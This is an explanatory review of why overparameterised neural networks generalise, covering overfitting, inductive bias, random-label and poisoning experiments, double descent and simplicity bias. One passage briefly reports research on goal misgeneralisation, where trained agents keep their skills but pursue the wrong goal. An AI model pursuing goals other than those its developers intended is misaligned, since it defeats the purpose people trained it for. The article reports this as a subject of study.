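# Evidence that overparameterised neural networks generalise as people intend

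## Why generalisation by oversized networks needs an explanation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". The output it gives for each input depends on its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them, that set how strongly each unit in the network responds to the units feeding into it. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. People then use the network on inputs that were not among the examples, and it *generalises* if its outputs on those are good too.

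Many neural networks are *overparameterised*, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data in many different ways, including by memorising it. In practice, large networks usually do well on new inputs, though classical statistics gives reasons to expect a model of that size to do little more than memorise its examples, which would make it useless on anything else. Researchers have long tried to explain this. The question now also matters in AI safety, where some researchers treat the good record of these networks as evidence about whether future AI systems will pursue the goals people meant them to have.

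### Training and testing

In the standard case, each example in the *training set* pairs an input with a correct label. The network starts with random parameters, so its first outputs are close to noise. A *loss function* measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a new small batch of examples, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction.

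*Training error* is the share of training examples the network gets wrong. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) observe in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that SGD routinely drives training error to zero. A model with zero training error *interpolates* its data.

A network can reach zero training error without learning anything general. Dive into Deep Learning's *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of predicting dementia from genetic markers. Every patient's genes are unique (identical twins aside), so a model could memorise each patient's diagnosis, which would not help with new patients. Researchers therefore set some examples aside at random before training and measure *test accuracy*, the share of these held-out examples that the network gets right. Because the split is random, the held-out examples come from the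 same source as the training examples, but inputs in later use may not. A classifier trained on X-rays from three hospitals and then installed in a fourth faces a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. Its test accuracy does not measure how well it handles that shift.

### The classical expectation

Curve fitting is the textbook illustration of what should go wrong when a model has too many parameters. In *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, Bishop (2006) takes ten points from a sine wave, adds a little random noise to each, and fits polynomials (sums of powers of *x* with adjustable coefficients) to them. A straight line misses the shape of the wave, while a third-order polynomial follows it closely. The ninth-order polynomial has ten coefficients, one for each point, and passes through all ten points exactly, so its training error is zero.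 But it swings wildly between the points, its largest coefficient exceeds a million, and its error on fresh points is very large.

This is called *overfitting*. *Deep learning* (2021), a review by statisticians, notes that people often use the word both for fitting the data too closely and for the bad predictions that supposedly follow. The classical view links the two through the *bias-variance trade-off*. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) describes this as the view that a model should be rich enough to express the real structure in the data and simple enough to avoid fitting spurious patterns. Vardi's *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) summarises the practical advice as choosing a model "not more expressive than necessary".

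Neural networks often work well despite going against this advice. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, an online essay on a rival theory of generalisation, compares them with polynomials. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should, by default, generalise very poorly, but a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits generalises well. Adding parameters typically improves the network but is likely to make the polynomial worse. The essay argues that some of the network's parameters are redundant, but far too few to make it effectively a small model, since networks can often also fit images with randomly assigned labels. Networks can therefore represent solutions that generalise poorly, but training doesn't usually find them.

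There is a dissenting view on how strange this is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a huge polynomial generalises perfectly well once the fitting procedure prefers low-order terms. He adds to the loss a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its order:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ *γ*ʲ *w*ⱼ², with *γ* > 1,

where *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of *x*ʲ. If the points lie on a straight line, then the cheapest exact fit is the straight line, however many higher terms are available. If the points are more complicated, the higher terms come in as needed. Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial fitted this way with a plain 15th-order polynomial and a second-order one, on three problems and a range of training-set sizes, and the penalised version was as good as or better than both throughout. He concludes that counting parameters is a poor way of measuring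 complexity, and that nothing here is special to neural networks.

Wilson seems to be right about the polynomials, but in his example a person wrote the preference for low-order terms into the loss. Networks can generalise without any such explicit penalty, so the more precise question about them is what takes its place.

(Wilson also notes that large language models are in many cases not overparameterised. The puzzle in its pure form is therefore about other networks. But no finite body of text settles what a model should do with every new prompt, so the question of which solution training selects arises for language models too.)

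### A problem with eight possible inputs

Only one ninth-order polynomial passes through Bishop's ten points, but an overparameterised model can fit its training data exactly in many ways, and how well it generalises depends on which fit training produces. A case small enough to write out in full shows why this matters.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine a learner predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no facts: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour, and whether it reeks. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule says "tasty" or "not tasty" for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the learner has tried five kinds, with the results below. The last two columns give the predictions of two rules that both fit those results.

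| Hot | Bright | Reeks | Tasty, as seen in training | Rule: "hot" | Rule: "hot and not bright" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | unseen | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | unseen | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes | unseen | yes | no |

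Each of the three unseen rows could be tasty or not, so 2³ = 8 of the 256 rules fit the training data perfectly. If the true rule is that hot oatmeal is tasty, one of the eight gets all three unseen rows right, three get two right, three get one right, and one gets none right. A learner that picks among the eight with equal probability gets 1.5 of the 3 rows right on average, or 50%.

The same holds whichever rule is true, because on every unseen row four of the surviving rules give "tasty" and four give "not tasty". More data does not help this learner, because after seven rows two rules remain, and they give opposite answers for the eighth. In a larger problem with seven yes/no inputs, there are 128 rows, and Mingard and colleagues calculate that about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions still fit after training on 64 of them. A learner that chooses evenly among those functions still has only a 50% chance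 of being right on each unseen row.

So a learner that reliably beats chance on unseen rows must favour some of the fitting rules over others, and whatever makes it do so is its *inductive bias*. A learner biased towards short rules would pick "hot" here. It would get all three unseen rows right if the true rule is "hot", but only one of them if the true rule is "hot and not bright".

The *no-free-lunch theorem* is the general form of this trade-off. In one version, every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% across all possible yes/no problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits this version to the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer.

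Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert's theorem gives every possible labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about the next one, and that Wolpert never justified this assumption. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally well. They keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging, which is that any fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. This is enough to show that SGD on a neural network has some inductive bias, and that its success depends on how well that bias suits the problems people give it.

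### Measuring simplicity

The leading candidate for that bias is a preference for simple solutions. To test this, researchers need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on taste. Most start from *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record. The measure also applies to rules, since one can write a rule as the list of its answers (the rule "hot" above is a string of eight yeses and noes).

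Simple objects are rare. Goldblum and colleagues give the standard bound that at most one string in 512 of any given length has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. In the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, the physicist Ard Louis concludes that most functions that fit a given training set are complex too, so a learner without a strong bias against complexity would almost always end up with a complex one.

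Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure of having the shortest program, one would have to know what every shorter program does, but some of those never stop running, and there is no general method for telling which. A compression program can therefore prove that an object has a short description, but failing to compress it proves little. Researchers use such methods as proxies. Mingard and colleagues use a Lempel-Ziv measure, from the same family of methods as common file compressors, which counts how many new patterns appear as a string is read from left to right. Proxies can miss simple structure. For example, the digits of pi come from a short program, but a method that searches for repetition would treat them as random. The choice of programming language also changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed amount, which can exceed the differences of interest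 for an object as small as an eight-row rule.

Proxies are enough to show that real data are far from random. A trained network that predicts labels better than chance can be used to compress them, because one can store the network and a short code for correcting its errors instead of the labels themselves. Goldblum and colleagues used this method on image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried, and compressed the labels to well below the size that random labels would need.

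### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of this subject often conflate the claims that networks score well on held-out data, that they prefer simple solutions, and that they generalise as people intend.

Networks score well on held-out data for a great many tasks, but test accuracy does not explain why. It is only weak evidence of a bias towards simplicity. As Louis (2025) stresses in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, such a bias leads to good predictions only if the data are simple in a similar sense. Good scores might also come from some other bias that happens to suit the data.

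To test directly whether networks tend towards simple solutions, researchers have to compare solutions that fit the training data equally well, using a stated measure of complexity. They can draw parameters at random and record which functions come up most often, or train many networks on the same examples and check whether the functions they learn are simpler than other functions that fit equally well. Neither experiment requires researchers to specify what the network was intended to do.

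A network can generalise well to held-out data without learning the rule people intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned where the objects were rather than what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Held-out pictures from the same source can't show which rule the network learned, since all three give the same answers on them. Geirhos and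 colleagues call the location rule a *shortcut*, meaning a rule that passes every test drawn from the training source but fails under a distribution shift where the intended rule would still work.

Evidence about whether a network has learned the intended rule therefore has to come from inputs on which that rule and others that fit the training data give different answers. How the network fails on those inputs also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes agents trained by reward that stop taking useful actions in a new setting from those that keep their skills but use them for the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the second failure can occur even when the designers specified the task correctly.

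A preference for simplicity can help or hurt here. If the cook in the oatmeal example meant "hot and not bright", a learner that favours short rules gets two of the three unseen bowls wrong, even though it fits all the training labels and its bias works as described. The five labels are the same whichever rule the cook meant, so checking whether the learner picked up the intended rule requires asking the cook and then testing the learner on a bowl that is both hot and bright.

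## Fitting random labels and enlarging the network

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether networks generalise only because they have no room to memorise their training data. They showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that networks can often fit images with randomly assigned labels.

### The random-label experiment

They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "ship", with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on the same images with each label replaced by a random one. The network and the SGD settings stayed the same. Nothing connects an image to a random label, so a network can only get those training examples right by memorising them.

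Two of the four networks, small versions of Inception and AlexNet, are *convolutional*, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The other two are *fully connected*, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. One has a single hidden layer of 512 units, and the other has three such layers. The researchers also switched *regularisers*, which discourage overfitting, on and off during the experiments. They used *weight decay*, which penalises large parameters, and, for the convolutional networks, random cropping, which supplies slightly different versions of each image.

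| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers on | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers off | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
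| Fully connected, 1 layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With true labels and no regularisers, all four networks got every training image right. With random labels they did almost as well on the training images, while their test accuracy fell to the 10% that guessing would give. Fitting the random labels did not require retuning SGD, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The convolutional networks also reached zero training error when the researchers replaced the images with random pixels.

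The result nearly holds on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. When all the images were given random labels, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some tuning would have raised this to 100%.

They also proved that memorisation takes surprisingly few parameters. A network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* parameters can give any desired outputs on *n* examples, where *d* is the number of values in each input. The construction goes as follows:

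1. Choose *d* numbers that turn each image into a single score, so that the images stand in a line with no ties.
2. Add one hidden unit per image. Each unit outputs zero below some threshold and rises steadily above it. Place the threshold just below that image's score and above the score of the image before.
3. Set the weights from left to right. The first unit's weight fixes the output for the first image. The second unit is still at zero there, so its weight can correct the second image without disturbing the first, and so on down the line.

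The CIFAR-10 images, as cropped for this experiment, have 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values each, so 102,352 parameters would be enough to memorise the training set, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest of the four networks. The constructed network would be close to useless on new photographs, because its scores are unrelated to what the photographs show.

### What the experiment rules out

Limited capacity can't explain why these networks generalise. They could memorise the whole training set, and they did when that was the only way to fit the labels.

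This also undermines a family of theoretical guarantees that depend only on what a model *could* fit. One common measure is *Rademacher complexity*. Take *n* inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by flipping a coin. Find the function *h* in the model's repertoire that agrees best with those labels, and average over many rounds of coin flips:

complexity = average over coin flips of [ max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) ]

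If the repertoire contains a matching function for every possible labelling, the complexity is 1, the highest possible value. Classical theorems put an upper limit on the gap between training and test error. The limit grows with the complexity, and at 1 it is so loose that every model satisfies it. The complexity is also the same for true and random labels, since the repertoire is the same, so it can't explain why Inception without regularisers had a gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones.

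Regularisers don't explain most of the generalisation either, because it remains when they are removed. Removing them lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points. On ImageNet, test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Nor does SGD's success at reducing training error explain generalisation, because SGD also succeeds on random labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that a proof that SGD reaches zero training error may reveal nothing about generalisation.

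The experiment doesn't show what leads training to a good solution when the labels are true. Zhang and colleagues could answer this fully only for linear models, which multiply each input feature by a coefficient and add up the results. With more coefficients than examples, infinitely many choices of coefficients fit the data exactly. Suppose SGD starts with all of them at zero. Each step adds some multiple of a training input to the list of coefficients, so the final list is a weighted sum of training inputs. Only one exact fit has that form, and it has the smallest *norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients) of all the exact fits. SGD therefore selects the smallest-norm fit even though nothing in the loss favours small coefficients.

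This smallest-norm solution can generalise very well. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its test error was 1.2% with a large fixed set of features, and 0.6% when the researchers first preprocessed the images with a filter. But preprocessing also raised the norm from about 220 to 390. A small norm may indicate a good solution among those built from the same features, but it is a poor guide to which features to use. The researchers considered it a very small part of the explanation for generalisation.

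In another variation, they randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fit every training label, including the wrong ones, but test accuracy fell steadily rather than collapsing as the share of random labels grew. Researchers call it *benign overfitting* when a model fits noise exactly but still predicts well. One can picture a smooth curve with a very narrow spike through each mislabelled point, so that it is wrong only close to those points.

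### Poisoned networks

Memorising random labels shows that a network can represent bad solutions when no good one exists. It is less obvious that training on *true* labels could also end in a bad solution. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, went looking for such solutions by "poisoning" the loss:

loss = (1 − β) × (penalty for wrong answers on the training set) + β × (penalty for *right* answers on the poison set)

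The poison set contains more examples from the same source, and β is the share of each batch drawn from it. A large enough network can bring both terms to zero, which means it classifies the training set correctly and the poison set incorrectly.

Their plotted example is a "swiss roll", two classes of points on a plane arranged as interleaved spirals. Ordinary SGD found a network with perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. The researchers then went back to the parameters SGD had passed through, at every tenth pass over the data, and started the poisoned training from each of these points. Every time they found a solution nearby with almost perfect training accuracy and test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. (The plot squeezes a space of very many dimensions into two, so it illustrates the closeness of these solutions without measuring it.)

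The same thing happened with photographs of house numbers. Two copies of one network started from identical parameters and both reached 100% training accuracy, but the ordinary copy scored 97.1% on test data and the poisoned copy scored 28.2%. The ordinary loss is essentially the same at both solutions, so it doesn't explain why SGD would reach one rather than the other.

This shows that the bad solutions exist and that gradient-based training can reach them, but not how common they are, since reaching them took many extra examples and a loss that rewarded wrong answers. The researchers explain why ordinary training misses them by the *volume hypothesis*, the idea that solutions that generalise well fill far more of the parameter space than solutions that don't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) extended the poisoning experiment to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the poisoned solutions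 occupied less volume there too, even when the mislabelled additions made up only about 3% of the training set.

Whatever the mechanism is, it does not seem to be specific to SGD. Huang and colleagues trained one image classifier with 13 different methods, two of which used no gradients, and all 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model from another of their comparisons. The linear model, which used pixel values and products of pairs of pixel values, had 298,369 parameters, and the convolutional network they compared it with had 269,722. Both fit the CIFAR-10 training set, but the linear model scored 49% on test images and the convolutional network 92%. The fully connected networks in the random-label experiment also scored only about 50%. So models can have enough parameters to memorise the data and their generalisation can still be good or mediocre, and an explanation has to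 account for the difference.

Huang and colleagues also built a problem on which the networks' bias leads to the wrong answer. Red and blue points lie in concentric rings, and a person would separate the innermost red and blue rings with a circle. The network learns this circle when the gap between the two rings is wide. When the researchers narrowed the gap, a circle would have had to pass very close to many points, and the network instead learned a contorted boundary that picked out red points individually and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. This suggests that the bias is towards boundaries well away from the training points. Such boundaries often, but not always, coincide with the right answer.

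### Double descent

Other evidence comes from varying the size of the model. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that as a model grows, its test error often falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern they named *double descent*. Classical advice implies that error would keep rising after the first minimum.

Their clearest experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits and a simplified two-layer network. They chose the first layer's parameters at random and kept them fixed, which gives *N* random features of each image. They fitted only the *N* coefficients that combine those features, so they could compute the best fit exactly, with no risk of stopping training too soon. When several sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, they used the one with the smallest norm.

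While *N* is well below 10,000, the model can't fit all the digits, and adding features at first reduces both training and test error. As *N* approaches 10,000, training error keeps falling towards zero but test error rises. At *N* = 10,000, the model has as many coefficients as examples, just enough to fit them all. This is the *interpolation threshold*, where test error peaks. In this experiment, the model at the peak couldn't classify new digits at all. Beyond 10,000, test error falls again, eventually below that of the best small model.

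A small calculation shows why models generalise so badly at the threshold. Suppose a model has one spare coefficient and has fitted every example except one, where noise leaves its output off by 0.1. The spare coefficient's feature happens to have a value of only 0.01 on that example, so the coefficient has to be 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 to correct the output. On a new input where the feature has a value of 1, the output will then be off by 10. Now add a second spare feature, with a value of 1 on the example being corrected. Many pairs of coefficients make the correction, and the pair with the smallest norm is about 0.001 and 0.1, which barely changes the output on other inputs.

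So extra features make it possible to fit the same data with smaller coefficients. In the MNIST experiment, the norm peaked at the threshold and then fell. Belkin and colleagues also fitted a curve through ten points, first with 40 random features and then with 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, but the norm fell from about 695 to about 159 with the larger number of features, and the curve was visibly smoother.

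All models beyond the threshold fit the training data perfectly, so the second descent must come from which of the perfect fits the procedure selects. Double descent is therefore fairly direct evidence of an inductive bias that suits the data and takes effect more fully as the model grows. In the random-feature model, people chose this bias by selecting the solution with the smallest norm, but in deep networks it arises without anyone specifying it.

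In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in deep networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, ranging from very narrow to full width, on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomly corrupted. They trained each version for 4,000 passes over the data. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the point where the network was just wide enough to fit the training set, and fell again.

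### Noise, early stopping and extra data

Wrong labels greatly affect the size of the peak. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, the ResNets showed only a plateau near the threshold, which grew into a peak as the researchers added label noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, there was a peak even without added noise. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports a peak on unaltered CIFAR-10 for smaller five-layer networks, and suggests that mistakes in the original labels may contribute. In the same experiments, corrupting 10% and then 20% of the labels raised the peak and moved it towards larger networks, since fitting more noise takes more parameters.

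Nakkiran and colleagues give an intuition for this. At the threshold, effectively only one solution fits the training data, and making it fit even slightly wrong labels destroys its structure everywhere else. For larger networks, many solutions fit the data, and SGD finds one that fits the wrong labels while still doing well on new data. In support of this, averaging the predictions of several networks helped considerably near the threshold, as one would expect if each network made different errors. The researchers consider a full explanation for deep networks an open question.

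Longer training, like a larger model, can take a network across the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error, on average. Longer training raises this number. A large network can therefore start below the threshold and cross it during training, and its test error then falls, rises and falls again. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found this for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, but only above a certain width. In narrower networks, test error did not fall again within 4,000 passes through the training data.

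Adding training examples can also make a network perform worse, because it moves the threshold to a larger model size. In a German-to-English translation task, some networks did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000, because they could only just fit the larger dataset.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that raising effective complexity reduces test error whenever that complexity is "sufficiently" below or above the number of examples, and may increase it in between. They admit they can't say how far is sufficient, and their 10% cut-off for "roughly zero" training error is a rule of thumb. The conjecture organises the results well but would be hard to refute as it stands.

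Regularisation can hide the peak completely. Weight decay limits the size of the coefficients, and *early stopping* (ending training when error on held-out data no longer improves) keeps the network from fitting the last, most damaging examples. Belkin and colleagues suggest that this is partly why few people had noticed double descent earlier. Regularisation also makes the peak less important in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that one should no longer expect double descent with early stopping and SGD, and that this may explain why it generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size.

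### Wilson's reply

Wilson, whose penalised polynomial appeared in the previous section, accepts that benign overfitting and double descent are real but thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from them. In his view, neither is unique to neural networks or requires a new theory of generalisation.

Wilson's central idea is the *soft inductive bias*, which leaves every solution available but favours some over others. The penalty on high-order terms is one example. A convolutional network, by contrast, is built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image. One could instead start from a fully connected network and add a penalty for treating positions differently. This network will behave much like a convolutional one if position doesn't matter, but it can still use information about position, despite the penalty, if it matters a little. Wilson cites work on molecules, whose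 properties don't change when they are rotated, in which a soft preference for this symmetry did as well as building it in. Where a symmetry held only approximately or not at all, the soft preference did much better.

Benign overfitting follows fairly directly from this. It requires a model flexible enough to fit anything, a loss that requires fitting the data, and a preference for the simplest exact fit. Wilson's penalised polynomial meets all three conditions, and he shows that a 150th-order version fits pure noise exactly. He then reproduces the partly randomised CIFAR-10 experiment with a *Gaussian process*, an established statistical method that works directly with probabilities over functions. The Gaussian process fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and its test accuracy declined gradually as the share of wrong labels rose, much as the neural networks' had.

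Double descent also occurs in linear regression. In Wilson's example, each feature of a linear model is the right answer plus random noise. Past the threshold, adding features spreads the signal over more coefficients, the data constrain each one less, and test error falls. He traces reports of the effect back to 1989. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that, as in the translation result, adding examples can raise test error when the number of coefficients stays fixed.

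Wilson accepts that Rademacher complexity fails here, since it penalises a model for everything it could have fit. But decades-old guarantees penalise a model only for the complexity of the solution it found, judged by a preference over solutions that is fixed in advance, and these guarantees can remain informative for very large networks.

Wilson argues convincingly that these phenomena are not unique to deep learning. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) likewise cites earlier work by Belkin and others showing harmless interpolation in *kernel methods*, which are linear models with a very large fixed set of features. But this doesn't explain why neural networks have a bias that suits photographs. Results for three linear models show how much that bias matters. All three could fit the CIFAR-10 training set, but their scores differed because of their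 features. Huang and colleagues' model, built on pairs of pixels, scored 49%. Zhang and colleagues scored 54% with an unregularised kernel method applied to the pixels, and 83% when they first passed the images through a convolutional layer of 32,000 random filters, which is close to the 85.75% of their best unregularised network.

People chose those features, whereas a neural network learns most of its own. Wilson agrees that this is largely what sets networks apart. His example is estimating which way a face is turned. Two faces at the same angle can differ greatly pixel by pixel, but a network can learn an internal representation in which they are close together, and can then handle angles far from those in its training data. He says it isn't entirely clear why networks are so efficient at this, and that researchers are only beginning to understand how size affects their implicit biases.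 His argument therefore removes the mystery from overparameterisation itself, but doesn't explain what the networks' biases are or where they come from.

### Whether language models are overparameterised

Papers on this subject often include large language models among their examples. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) says that transformer-based language models, like image classifiers, often have little training data relative to their capacity. Wilson's contrary view, mentioned earlier, appears to be right for *pretraining*, the main stage of a language model's training, which uses huge amounts of text.

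A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so each token serves as a training example. Meta reported training its largest Llama 3.1 model (2024), which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. The smallest model in the same family has eight billion parameters and was trained on close to 1,900 tokens per parameter. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) has about a trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per parameter. By contrast, the Inception network that memorised CIFAR-10 had 33 parameters for every training example.

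These ratios alone don't settle the matter, because the number of parameters needed to fit an example depends on the task. Belkin and colleagues expect a network to need roughly as many parameters as the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes. This rule worked for their own two-layer networks, which they trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, giving a threshold of 40,000 parameters. For ImageNet the threshold is about a billion. Many networks used on that dataset are smaller, and they conclude that the classical account may suit those networks better. But the larger Inception network in the random-label experiment got 99.53% of the ImageNet training images right without regularisers, with far fewer than a billion parameters. One likely reason is that the rule is for matching target outputs exactly, while a classifier only needs to give the right class the highest score.

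Counting bits avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one random token takes 17 bits, and specifying 15.6 trillion of them takes about 265 trillion bits. At 16 bits each, the model's 405 billion parameters hold about 6.5 trillion bits. No training method could make the model memorise that many random tokens, because its parameters have too few distinct settings. The random CIFAR-10 labels amount to only about 166,000 bits, and the small Inception network's parameters (at 32 bits each) hold over 300 times as many.

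Real text is much more predictable than random tokens. But even if the preceding text left only one bit of uncertainty about each token, the total would be 15.6 trillion bits, more than twice what the parameters can hold.

Pretraining ends well short of zero training error. Developers typically go through most of the text only once or a few times, so the model has little opportunity to memorise it, although models reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that recur often. Many short stretches of text also have several different continuations in the training data, and no model can predict all of them with certainty. The second descent in double descent occurs among models that fit their training data completely, so pretraining takes place in a different regime.

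The position reverses when developers *fine-tune* a language model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. A few thousand short documents might contain one or two million tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model then has thousands of parameters per token, and with enough passes over the documents it could memorise them all. At this stage language models are overparameterised in the same sense as the image classifiers, and the fine-tuning data are consistent with many different behaviours on other inputs.

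## Small networks learning Boolean functions

Researchers have measured simplicity bias most directly in small networks that learn *Boolean functions*, which are rules over a few yes/no inputs, like those in the oatmeal example. These are easier to study because one can write out each rule in full. With photographs or text, far too many functions fit the training data for anyone to measure how complex each one is. The usual version is the seven-input problem mentioned earlier. Its table has 128 rows, so each function is a string of 128 yes/no answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions.

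### The prior over functions

One can find out which functions an untrained network is most likely to compute by choosing its parameters at random many times and recording its outputs on all 128 inputs each time. The *prior over functions*, P(f), is the probability that a random choice of parameters produces the function f. If every function were equally likely, each would have P(f) = 2⁻¹²⁸, and the same function would practically never come up twice.

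Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran this experiment on a network with two hidden layers of 40 units and about 2,000 parameters. Its units were *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which output zero when their total input is negative and pass a positive input on unchanged. The network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions, but in up to ten billion draws some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by how often they appeared, probability was roughly inversely proportional to rank *r*:

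P(f) ≈ 1 / (128 × ln 2 × *r*) ≈ 1 / (89*r*)

This pattern is called *Zipf's law*. By this formula, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws. Ten billion draws find only the most common functions, but if the pattern holds for the rest, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution barely changed the curve.

### Which functions come up most often

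The researchers measured complexity with the Lempel-Ziv proxy described earlier. One version cuts the string of answers into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it stops being a copy of something earlier in the string. Simpler strings need fewer pieces, as in these examples with 16 answers each:

| String | Pieces | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0 · 000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
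| 0110100010111001 | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 0101 · 1100 · 1 | 7 |

A suitably scaled count stands in for the Kolmogorov complexity K(f). All the functions that came up often had low complexity, and the probabilities stayed below a limit:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(f) + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

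The limit comes from algorithmic information theory, and it also holds for quite different systems, such as the folding of RNA molecules. If the procedure for turning parameters into functions is simple, a likely function must have a short description. One can describe a function by giving the procedure and a codeword, with the shortest codewords assigned to the most likely functions. A function that comes up once in 2¹⁰ draws needs a codeword of about ten bits, so its shortest description can't be much longer than that.

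The evidence that networks are biased comes from experiments, not from this argument. The limit would also hold if all functions were equally likely, and it allows some simple functions to be rare. The bias doesn't depend on the Lempel-Ziv measure, since a function's probability also correlated with the length of its shortest logical expression and with how rarely its answer changes when one input is flipped. But the measures disagree on some functions, and Valle Pérez and colleagues consider it an open question which best captures the regularities of real problems.

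They also trained the network on various target functions and found that test error rose with the target's complexity, as one would expect from a bias towards simplicity. But they could not vary the strength of the bias, so some other property of the network could have been responsible.

### Weakening the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to change how strongly networks favour simple functions. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve centred on zero and varied its standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and used *tanh*, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, instead of ReLU.

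A larger σ_w weakens the simplicity bias of tanh networks. Large weights push tanh units onto the flat ends of the curve, where each unit acts much like a switch. A small change in the input can then flip a few units in the first layer, which flip more in the next, and after ten layers similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The bias of ReLU networks barely changed with σ_w. A ReLU doesn't level off for large inputs, so larger weights mostly scale up the network's output without changing which inputs get a "yes".

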